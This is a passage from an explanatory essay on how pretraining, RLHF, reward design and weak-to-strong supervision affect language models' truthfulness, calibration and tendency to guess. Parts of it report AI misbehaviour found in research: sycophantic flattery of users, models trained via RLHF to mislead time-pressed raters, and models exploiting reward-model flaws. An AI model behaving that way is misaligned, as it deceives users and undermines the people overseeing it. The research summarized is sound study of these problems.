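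The effect of tuning also depended on how much people disagreed about a question. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning made predictions worse on the most divisive questions. For a question with two options, the benefit disappeared when people split about 76% to 24%.

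Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to give some probability to everything people might write, while tuning teaches it to concentrate on a single good answer. Suppose a question splits people 55% to 45%. A model that predicts everyone will choose the more popular answer is off by 45 points, while one that predicts an even split is off by 5. The team estimated that tuning raised scores by about 6.5 points, probably by improving instruction-following, but lowered them by 1.7 points by making predictions less varied.

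Predictions were also less accurate when Hu and colleagues asked about a particular group rather than the whole population. The score fell by about 10 points on average for groups defined by how religious they were, but by only about 1 point for men or women. The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so the typical drop is probably smaller. Still, the drop suggests that models have a better picture of the average person than of how people differ.

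More reasoning barely changed the scores, raising o4-mini's from 27.8 to 29.0 and lowering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 40.8 to 39.5. Across eight models, the scores had a correlation of 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, but only 0.48 with results on a mathematics competition. With so few models this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that larger models predict people better partly because they have learned more from what people have written about themselves.

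### Prediction without understanding

A more specialized approach is to train a model directly on human behaviour. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama models on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments, to make what they call a foundation model of human cognition. On SimBench, which covers many kinds of question outside that training, the Centaur version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 8.5, better than the base model but about half the 16.6 of the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Centaur did preserve the base model's ability to predict divided opinions. Any improvement over the base model comes from fine-tuning, so Centaur isn't evidence about the effect of scaling pretraining.

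Critics have questioned whether Centaur is a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition because it offers no mechanism for how people reach decisions. Such a system could fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data unrelated to people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's outputs doesn't show that a system thinks as they do.

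These objections matter for the claim that a model has a more accurate picture of people. A model could predict which option most people choose without representing the beliefs and goals that lead them to it, just as the model that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly had not learned the law of gravity. The objections don't make Centaur's predictions any less accurate, and a company testing a survey may not care about mechanisms.

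### Passing as a person

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test with university students and people recruited online. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges in both groups picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual person. Judges could not reliably distinguish Llama 3.1 405B, given the same kind of prompt, from a person.

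Without the persona prompt, neither model passed reliably. Judges recruited online could not tell the models from people, but student judges could. The prompt changed the outcome without changing the model's size or training, so pretraining alone can't explain the result. The experiment compared finished chatbots and did not separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

Passing the test also requires less understanding of people than one might think. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), which reports an earlier experiment with GPT-4, found that judges based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and social and emotional traits (27%). A chatbot can get these right with any judge by writing casually and sounding friendly. ELIZA, a 1960s program that applied fixed rules to the user's words and had no picture of the judge, passed in 22% of games, slightly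 more often than GPT-3.5 (20%).

For the same reason, warmth is poor evidence of understanding. A chatbot can reply kindly to anyone who mentions a bad day without working out why it was bad or what would help. Researchers would have to check its inferences against what the person believed, wanted or did next to show that it understood. Turing's test does not ask judges to do that.

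## What does reinforcement learning from human feedback add or take away?

Developers apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) after pretraining, and it gives chatbots much of their friendly and helpful manner. It adds few facts, but it can greatly change how a model uses the facts it has and how often it answers "I don't know." These changes can make the model more or less truthful, because RLHF strengthens whatever the developers reward.

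### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers people had written. The model then wrote several answers to each of many requests, and people ranked the answers from best to worst.

These rankings serve to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. Training adjusts the scores to fit this equation for any two answers A and B:

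probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

σ is the logistic function, as in the formula for recalling references. If A scores two points more than B, the reward model predicts that a person would choose A about 88% of the time.

The language model then generates answers to new requests. The reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Because people don't have to judge every answer, the model can train on far more of them.

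The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model that practises long enough will find them. It might discover, for example, that some odd phrase earns a high score although no person would like it. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Training maximizes the average of:

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here y is an answer, π(y) is its probability under the current model, and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 1,000 times more probable loses about 0.7 points.

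### Why RLHF changes answers more than knowledge

If training maximized this quantity perfectly, the result would be a reweighted version of the starting model:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

RLHF mostly changes how often a model gives answers that it could already produce. Suppose a user asks for a birthday that the model hasn't learned. The starting model answers "I don't know" 2% of the time and otherwise names a date. If "I don't know" scores one point more than any date and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.2, training will raise that rate to about 75%. If it scores one point less, the rate will fall to about one in 7,000. A modest preference among raters can therefore determine whether a model usually answers "I don't know" or names a date. But the ratings can't teach the model the right date, because raters who don't know it will score all 365 about equally.

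Raters who look up the right answer still convey very little information. Each choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons provide at most 100,000 bits. That is enough to record the details of about 2,000 of the invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, whereas a model with 100 million parameters can store the details of nearly four million.

Results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fit this account. On the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

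RLHF can still make answers more accurate when a model has learned both a true answer and a false one. The web has many pages that repeat popular myths and many that debunk them. A base model may follow a question with either the myth or the correction, and RLHF can teach it to give the correction.

### Early results in both directions

InstructGPT's results seemed to show that RLHF makes models more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, such as summarization, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

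OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also gave results for the version that had only been through fine-tuning:

| Version | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | Made-up information (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 22% | 41% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 21% | 8% |
| After RLHF | 41% | 17% |

The final figure differs slightly from the paper's 21%, but the pattern is clear. All of the improvement on misconceptions came from RLHF. Fine-tuning produced the reduction in made-up information, and RLHF then reversed part of that reduction. We can't learn much from either column about how many facts the model knew, since TruthfulQA mainly tests whether a model repeats myths and the other tasks supplied the facts.

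InstructGPT also sometimes accepted a question's false premise and sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging arose partly because they had asked raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. If so, how cautiously a model answers depends partly on what developers ask raters to look for.

RLHF also had mixed effects on GPT-4. According to the technical report, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and most of GPT-4's advantage appeared after RLHF. But post-training made its calibration worse. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the probability GPT-4 gave an option and how often options given that probability were right was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 points after post-training.

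*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an earlier Anthropic paper by Kadavath and colleagues, suggests that this damage is partly superficial. Models trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated because their probabilities were too extreme, and a single adjustment that spread the probabilities more evenly largely fixed the problem. The models must therefore have retained most of the information about which answers were doubtful, though a user reading a confident sentence would not see it.

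### Confident and agreeable answers

Raters often can't tell which of two answers is true. They may not have time to check, or may not know the subject well enough, so they rely on how an answer sounds.

A small bias can then have a large effect. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a confident answer or a hedged one, and raters choose the confident one 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score the confident answer about 0.4 points higher. If β is 0.1, full optimization multiplies the odds of the confident answer by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so the model will give it 98% of the time. In practice, developers stop well before full optimization, but the model still shifts toward confident answers.

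*Relying on the Unreliable* (Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined comparison data that developers use for post-training and found that people tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people comparing answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over one that corrected it. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences probably contribute to sycophancy, models' habit of agreeing with users.

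In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. It later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

RLHF can also make errors harder for raters to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results under time limits. The models didn't get better at the tasks, but people approved wrong answers more often, by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. Better-informed raters or tools that check facts for them would reduce the problem, but both make each comparison more expensive.

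### Why exam-style tests reward guessing

Replacing raters with an answer key removes the advantage of sounding confident but creates another incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank.

On an exam that gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model whose best answer has probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering. Answering therefore beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

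Now suppose that a wrong answer costs k points. The average score for answering becomes:

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. To set the threshold at some other confidence t, the test's designers can solve t = k/(1 + k) for k, which gives a penalty of t/(1 − t). The last column below applies the formula to an answer that has a 60% chance of being right:

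| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence is above | Average score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests of language models, covering science, mathematics, programming and other skills. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions could lead the grader to score an honest "I don't know" below a helpful answer with some false details.

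"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that another specialized hallucination test probably wouldn't change much, since a developer whose model did well on it would still lose points on all the others. It proposes that the main tests penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. India's entrance exam for engineering colleges already does this, and the American SAT did in earlier years.

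Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because no single level of caution suits every purpose. A 60% chance of being right may be fine for a pub quiz but not for the dose of a medicine. If the instructions give the confidence threshold, the same model can do well at every threshold by answering more or less often, and researchers can vary the threshold to test whether it does.

The calculation shows how to get the best score on a test, but it doesn't show that tests made current models guess. Whether they did depends on how far developers train or select models to raise their scores, which developers rarely disclose. The proposal also assumes that a model can estimate p reasonably well. Web search wouldn't remove the incentive, because guessing would still raise a model's score whenever its search failed.

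### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In one common type of training, developers give a model mathematics problems with known answers, or programming tasks that software can test, and reward only correct results. This is the main way of teaching models to reason step by step before answering. It needs no human raters, so a wrong answer can't earn a reward by sounding convincing. But "I don't know" usually earns no reward, just like a wrong answer.

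OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, raised concerns about this method. Their system card gives the accuracy and hallucination rate on PersonQA, OpenAI's private test about people. The other columns follow if the hallucination rate is a share of all questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstained | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
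| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

The news site Candid.Technology reported that o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, although it was also the most accurate of the three models compared. According to OpenAI, o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct ones and more false ones. If o3 had guessed as rarely as o1, its hallucination rate would have been about 12%, lower than o1's.

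OpenAI said it needed more research to find the cause. Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because o1 was also trained with it. Reasoning doesn't always lead to guessing either, since gpt-5-thinking-mini, released a few months after o4-mini, guessed far less often on SimpleQA.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) provides better evidence about cause, because it compares models before and after such training. It tests them on mathematics problems created to have no answer, for example because a necessary number is missing. Ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable problems reduced how often models declined to answer the unsolvable ones, in some cases by more than 80%, because the models had learned always to give a solution.

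The same study found that models regained much of their willingness to decline to answer, and lost little accuracy on solvable problems, when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set and the reward favoured recognizing them. The improvement extended to factual questions, which suggests the models had learned something more general than how to spot a faulty mathematics problem.

### Rewards for abstaining

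*TruthRL* (2025) changes the reward so that a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, whereas ordinary training gives 0 for both. A correct answer still scores 1. By the formula above, a model should then answer only when it is more than 50% confident.

The method has the model answer each question several times and compares every attempt with the average for the group. Suppose eight attempts at a hard question produce one lucky guess, five wrong answers and two abstentions:

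| Attempt | Ordinary reward | Compared with average (0.125) | Three-way reward | Compared with average (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | 1 | Above | 1 | Above |
| Abstained (2) | 0 | Below | 0 | Above |
| Wrong (5) | 0 | Below | −1 | Below |

Under the ordinary reward, training makes lucky guesses more probable and discourages abstentions exactly as much as falsehoods. After enough questions like this, abstention nearly disappears, as it did in the experiments. The three-way reward makes abstention more probable on hard questions. On easy questions, where most attempts are correct, abstaining still earns less than the average reward, so training doesn't push the model to abstain on everything.

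*TruthRL* tested Llama and Qwen models on four sets of factual questions, with and without documents to consult. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, its method reduced hallucinations by 28.9% and improved a combined score, which rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones, by 21.1%.

Part of this gain comes from training on a reward that resembles the score. A user who would rather have an unreliable answer than none might prefer the model with ordinary training. But the experiment shows that changing the reward strongly affects how often a model abstains, even when its size stays the same.

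### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model that only answers or abstains hides the difference between 51% and 99% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Mehul Damani and colleagues, 2025) asks the model to state its confidence, q, along with its answer. The reward is:

c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting that probability as its confidence.

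For example, if an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 when the model's stated confidence is 30% and −0.27 when it is 90%. The ordinary reward would average 0.30 at any stated confidence.

On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining several facts, ordinary reinforcement learning left an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. The new reward cut the gap to about 3 points, and accuracy stayed almost the same. Calibration also improved on other kinds of questions. This method lets users or software discard doubtful answers, but unlike *TruthRL*, it doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers by itself.

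### Rewards for factual long answers

Biographies and medical explanations are harder to reward because they mix true and false claims. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues had Llama-2 7B write several answers to each prompt and used software to split the answers into claims. They estimated how many claims were true, either by checking Wikipedia or by measuring how often the model gave the same details when asked again. In each pair of answers, they marked the one they estimated to be more accurate as preferred, which let them train on preferences, as RLHF does, without human raters.

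The resulting model's error rate was 58% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. The version without Wikipedia had no outside check on which claims were true, so it must have improved by leaving out or changing the details in which it had the least confidence.

A model rewarded only for the share of its claims that are true can score well by writing one safe sentence. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Xilun Chen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to long answers and addressed this problem by rewarding detail and relevance as well as accuracy. Across six tests, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, with no loss of overall helpfulness. Answers also became 23% more detailed, so the model must have done more than delete risky claims.

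### What OpenAI reports for its 2026 models

OpenAI now reports factual errors in long answers to realistic requests as well as in short quiz answers. For *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a language model with web access checked each claim in the answers to three sets of difficult prompts. One set represented conversations that depend heavily on facts, one contained conversations in which users had reported errors, and one covered medical, legal and financial questions.

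The new version of GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates were more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI chose hard prompts for all three, so the results don't measure how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. The set of reported errors is also biased against older models, since it consists of conversations in which they had failed. But Sol improved about as much on the other two sets, so this bias can't explain its whole gain.

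Luna's result is particularly relevant to the effect of scale because OpenAI describes Luna, in the same document, as smaller than GPT-5.5 Instant. A smaller model can evidently make far fewer factual errors than its predecessor, although the improvement may not come from what it remembers. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) attributes Sol's better accuracy to better use of the sources it finds. It also says that Sol now offers a correction when agreeing wouldn't be useful, which suggests OpenAI was also trying to reduce sycophancy.

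The GPT-6 models followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears to measure how often a model misrepresents its own abilities, such as which tools it can use, rather than how often it gets facts such as dates of birth wrong. The announcement describes a test in which Astra was a third as likely as Sol to misrepresent its abilities, and the two percentages have almost exactly that ratio.

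OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among Astra's advances and says that OpenAI trained Sol and Luna, which are cheaper, with similar methods. *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's internal tests, and that Luna was most accurate when it used more reasoning effort.

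None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits improvements in alignment (how closely the model follows what people intend) to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Despite these gains, Astra's guessing rate on Artificial Analysis's test is still about 50%.

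## What can smaller models contribute to training a larger one?

When OpenAI post-trained GPT-4.5, it relied on people but also developed techniques for "training larger and more powerful models with data derived from smaller models". It credits these techniques with making GPT-4.5 easier to steer, better at understanding nuance and more natural in conversation. A smaller model can provide examples and feedback far more cheaply than people can. But it has usually learned fewer facts than the model it helps to train, and this gap can make the larger model less truthful.

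### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI did not say which smaller models it used, how much data came from them, or whether they wrote answers, scored answers or did something else. The system card describes the techniques under the heading of alignment, which suggests they were used in post-training rather than pretraining. The newsletter item *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* called OpenAI's techniques "unspecified".

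OpenAI did not attribute the fall in hallucination to this data, but the data could still have affected how often GPT-4.5 guesses. If it came from models like GPT-4o, which almost never abstained on SimpleQA, it would have contained few examples of saying "I don't know."

To support its claims about conversation, OpenAI asked human testers to compare GPT-4.5's answers with GPT-4o's. They preferred GPT-4.5 on 56.8% of creative queries, 63.2% of professional ones and 57.0% of everyday ones. (Deepranking.ai's *GPT-4.5*, a page of benchmark results, matches the figures to the query types.) In one example from the announcement, a user mentions having a hard time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 offers brief sympathy and asks whether the user wants to talk or would like a distraction, while the answer shown for comparison is a six-point list of advice.

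These margins are modest. In *On GPT-4.5*, Mowshowitz called the effects subtle and wanted to see the results with an "about the same" option. Without one, testers who see no difference still have to choose, which pulls the result towards 50%. For instance, if testers had picked at random on 40% of the professional queries, they would have preferred GPT-4.5 on 72% of the rest. The review also quotes the commentator Nathan Labenz, who pointed out that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30.

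The result may also depend on who is judging. Willison reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran an informal public poll comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won on four of the five prompts. Five prompts are too few to overturn OpenAI's figures. Neither comparison isolates what the smaller models contributed, because GPT-4.5 also had more pretraining and its own round of RLHF.

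### How developers use smaller models

The most established use of smaller models is as reward models in RLHF, where they can be much smaller than the model they help train. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was trained with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

A language model can also replace the human raters. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two answers according to a written principle, such as which one is less harmful. Its choices then train the reward model. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) notes that Constitutional AI still starts with a phase of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A principle can favor an honest "I don't know" over an invented date, but the model comparing the answers still has to recognize that the date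 is invented.

Smaller models can write example conversations that the larger model learns to imitate during fine-tuning. They can also filter data. OpenAI used its moderation system and safety classifiers to keep explicit and other harmful material out of GPT-4.5's training data. It didn't give the classifiers' sizes, but developers have good reason to keep such filters small, since a filter may have to process trillions of tokens.

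These methods suit the improvements that OpenAI credits to smaller models. A small model may be able to tell that a reply is stilted or ignores an instruction even if it knows far fewer facts than the model that wrote it.

### Can a student outperform its teacher?

If a large model only learned to copy a small one, it would lose much of the benefit of its size. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this happens. They wanted to study how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4.5's techniques developed from this work.

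The experiment had three steps:

1. The team fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct answers. The teacher then labelled new examples, getting some of them wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a large base model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with perfect labels. Its accuracy is called the ceiling.

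They then calculated how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student had closed:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that does no better than its teacher recovers none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. In the first group of tasks, the models answered 22 sets of two-choice language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In the second, they had to find the best move in chess puzzles. In the third, which used ChatGPT's own training data, they had to predict which of two answers people had preferred, as a reward model does.

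| Task | Gap recovered | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Falls |
| Predicting people's preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

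The larger student models outperformed their smaller teachers in nearly every case. But the result for preferences, which is the most relevant to chatbots, was poor. A large reward model trained in this simple way on a small model's judgements would be only slightly better than the small model. If GPT-4.5 benefited much from smaller models' judgements, OpenAI probably used a more sophisticated method.

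### Why students improve on their labels, and when they stop

Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the student has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so the labels mainly indicate which task to perform. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets the sarcastic ones wrong. A student that already represents sarcasm may learn to identify favourable reviews more easily than it learns the teacher's particular mistakes.

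Measurements of the models' activations support this. On some of the language tasks, probes trained with correct answers on the base models' activations were right 72% of the time on average. New probes were right 78% of the time after the models were fine-tuned on the teacher's flawed labels, and 82% after fine-tuning on correct answers. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations.

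Students still copied some of the teacher's mistakes, though larger students copied fewer. In many cases, students agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, which is possible only if they repeated some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language questions and about 5 on preferences, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

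Burns and colleagues found a different remedy for each task, but none worked on all of them. On language questions, they rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, they got better results by training two models of intermediate size along the way, each of which taught the next. For preferences, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which answers people had preferred, which recovered roughly another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap.

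They also warn that the results may be too optimistic, because the pretraining data probably contained questions much like the test questions, which would make the student's knowledge easier to bring out. They also measured only how well the reward models predicted preferences, and did not use them to train a chatbot.

Later research has clarified when a teacher's labels stop helping. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and calibration, and concludes that the teacher should be accurate and well calibrated and that the student should not train on its labels for too long. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) predicts that the student improves early and then plateaus at a level that depends on the errors in the labels, and that it improves only if it learned something relevant in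 pretraining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that a moderate number of labels works best, and cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which additional labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than its teacher.

To avoid passing on the teacher's errors, *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate, from the teacher's activations, which of the teacher's labels are correct. The student is trained only on the labels predicted to be correct. Each student can then teach a larger one, and this chain works better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly.

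The other approach passes on only what the small model learned in a particular round of training. *Allspark* (2026) describes several such methods, including one by Feng and colleagues that compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning. The large model writes an answer y and receives this reward:

reward = log π_after(y) − log π_before(y)

π_before and π_after are the probabilities the small model gives to y before and after its training. The reward is positive if training made y more probable. Suppose the small model never learned a person's birthday. Its training will hardly change the probability of any date, so the reward will be about the same for every date, and the large model can still use what it has learned. But if the small model has learned to answer "I don't know" to such questions, the reward will push the large model to do the same, even if it could give the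 correct date.

### Training on facts the student lacks

A student model can often work out the right answer to a language question or chess puzzle, but not an arbitrary fact, so a difference in knowledge between teacher and student is more serious for facts.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when fine-tuning includes facts that a model did not learn in pretraining. They used questions based on Wikidata, such as "Where is Benedict located?", and a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. To find out which facts the model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, varying the prompt and sometimes adding randomness. They classified a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, which was the case for about 36% of the facts.

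The team then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions that were all the same size but contained different kinds of facts. They either stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, or continued for 50 passes:

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on reliably known facts after 50 passes |
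|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The last column is the most worrying. It covers questions the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning, and none of the test questions appeared in the fine-tuning data. After 50 passes through unfamiliar facts, the model answered every question but got almost half of those in this column wrong.

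The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the damage came late in training. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the effect in a fitted equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Accuracy is a percentage, and the terms in brackets are shares of the whole fine-tuning set. If half the set is unknown facts, learning them all lowers accuracy by about 4 points. The measured drop for such a set was almost the same, from 43.0% when training stopped early to 38.8% after 50 passes. Removing the unknown facts prevented most of the drop.

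The damage also spread to unrelated subjects. Learning unfamiliar facts about the locations of places made the model worse at questions about who founded organizations. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to give answers that its own knowledge didn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence of another process that may contribute, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. A model that has just learned that Benedict is in Hubbard County might start placing other towns there.

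The study used one model and short answers, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The lesson still applies to any source of fine-tuning data, including experts who write excellent answers from their own knowledge. A smaller teacher is less likely to cause this problem, since it has usually learned fewer facts than the student, but it could if it had newer data or web search. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which a model became less factual when its training examples came from a version that could look things up. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 took such findings into account and matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

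The most useful examples were facts that the model recalled only sometimes. Training on them raised its accuracy on other such facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on reliably known facts. So the best fine-tuning data depends on what the model being trained already knows, which a developer can't learn by testing a smaller one.

### When the teacher knows less

More often, the smaller model lacks facts that the larger one has. If a small judge has learned the wrong founding year for a university, it may score the true year below the false one, and reinforcement learning will then make the larger model less likely to give the true year. Burns and colleagues found that students repeat some of their teachers' mistakes, which makes this risk plausible, although they did not test it on open-ended factual questions. Giving the judge access to reliable sources would help.

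A teacher that has learned fewer facts than its student can also train the student to abstain needlessly. Suppose the teacher can correctly answer 40 of 100 questions, and the student can answer the same 40 and 20 more. If the teacher writes "I don't know" for the other 60, 20 of those examples will train the student to abstain on questions it can answer. If the teacher guesses instead, nearly all 60 examples will be false.

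Even labels based on the student's own knowledge have a cost. Gekhman and colleagues took the fine-tuning set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The results below, for models stopped early, follow from the accuracy they report on the questions each model answered:

| Label for unknown facts | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Abstained | Guessing rate |
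|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 100% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 35% |

The new labels cut wrong answers by more than half, but the model also gave about 7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. Many users would accept that trade. Labels based on a smaller model's knowledge would probably reduce correct answers by more, because they would attach "I don't know" to more facts the student had learned.

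### Microsoft's decision to exclude model-written text

Microsoft was more cautious about using data from other models in 2026. According to Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1*, the company pretrained a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text written by people. It used no text generated by language models for pretraining and tried to remove any from the sources it collected.

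Microsoft's stated principle is that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". It argues that distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, adds abilities faster but makes the model less robust and harder to steer in long reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI, however, credits data from smaller models with making GPT-4.5 easier to steer. The two claims are compatible because OpenAI was describing alignment techniques, while Microsoft was mainly concerned with acquiring basic capabilities from other developers' models. During reinforcement learning, Microsoft itself used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output or that of a closely related version. The teacher and student then have much the same knowledge, which should limit the problems that Gekhman and colleagues found.

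MAI-Thinking-1 was pretrained without model-written text and scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, so a developer can build a strong reasoning model without such text in pretraining. That result doesn't show whether excluding it makes a model more truthful.

Before training its large model, Microsoft trained a series of smaller ones with the same basic design, starting at 3.9 billion parameters, and used them to test changes to the network and the data. It compared results at several sizes because the apparent benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as compute increases.

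## What does scaling pretraining cost, and what else buys the same gain?

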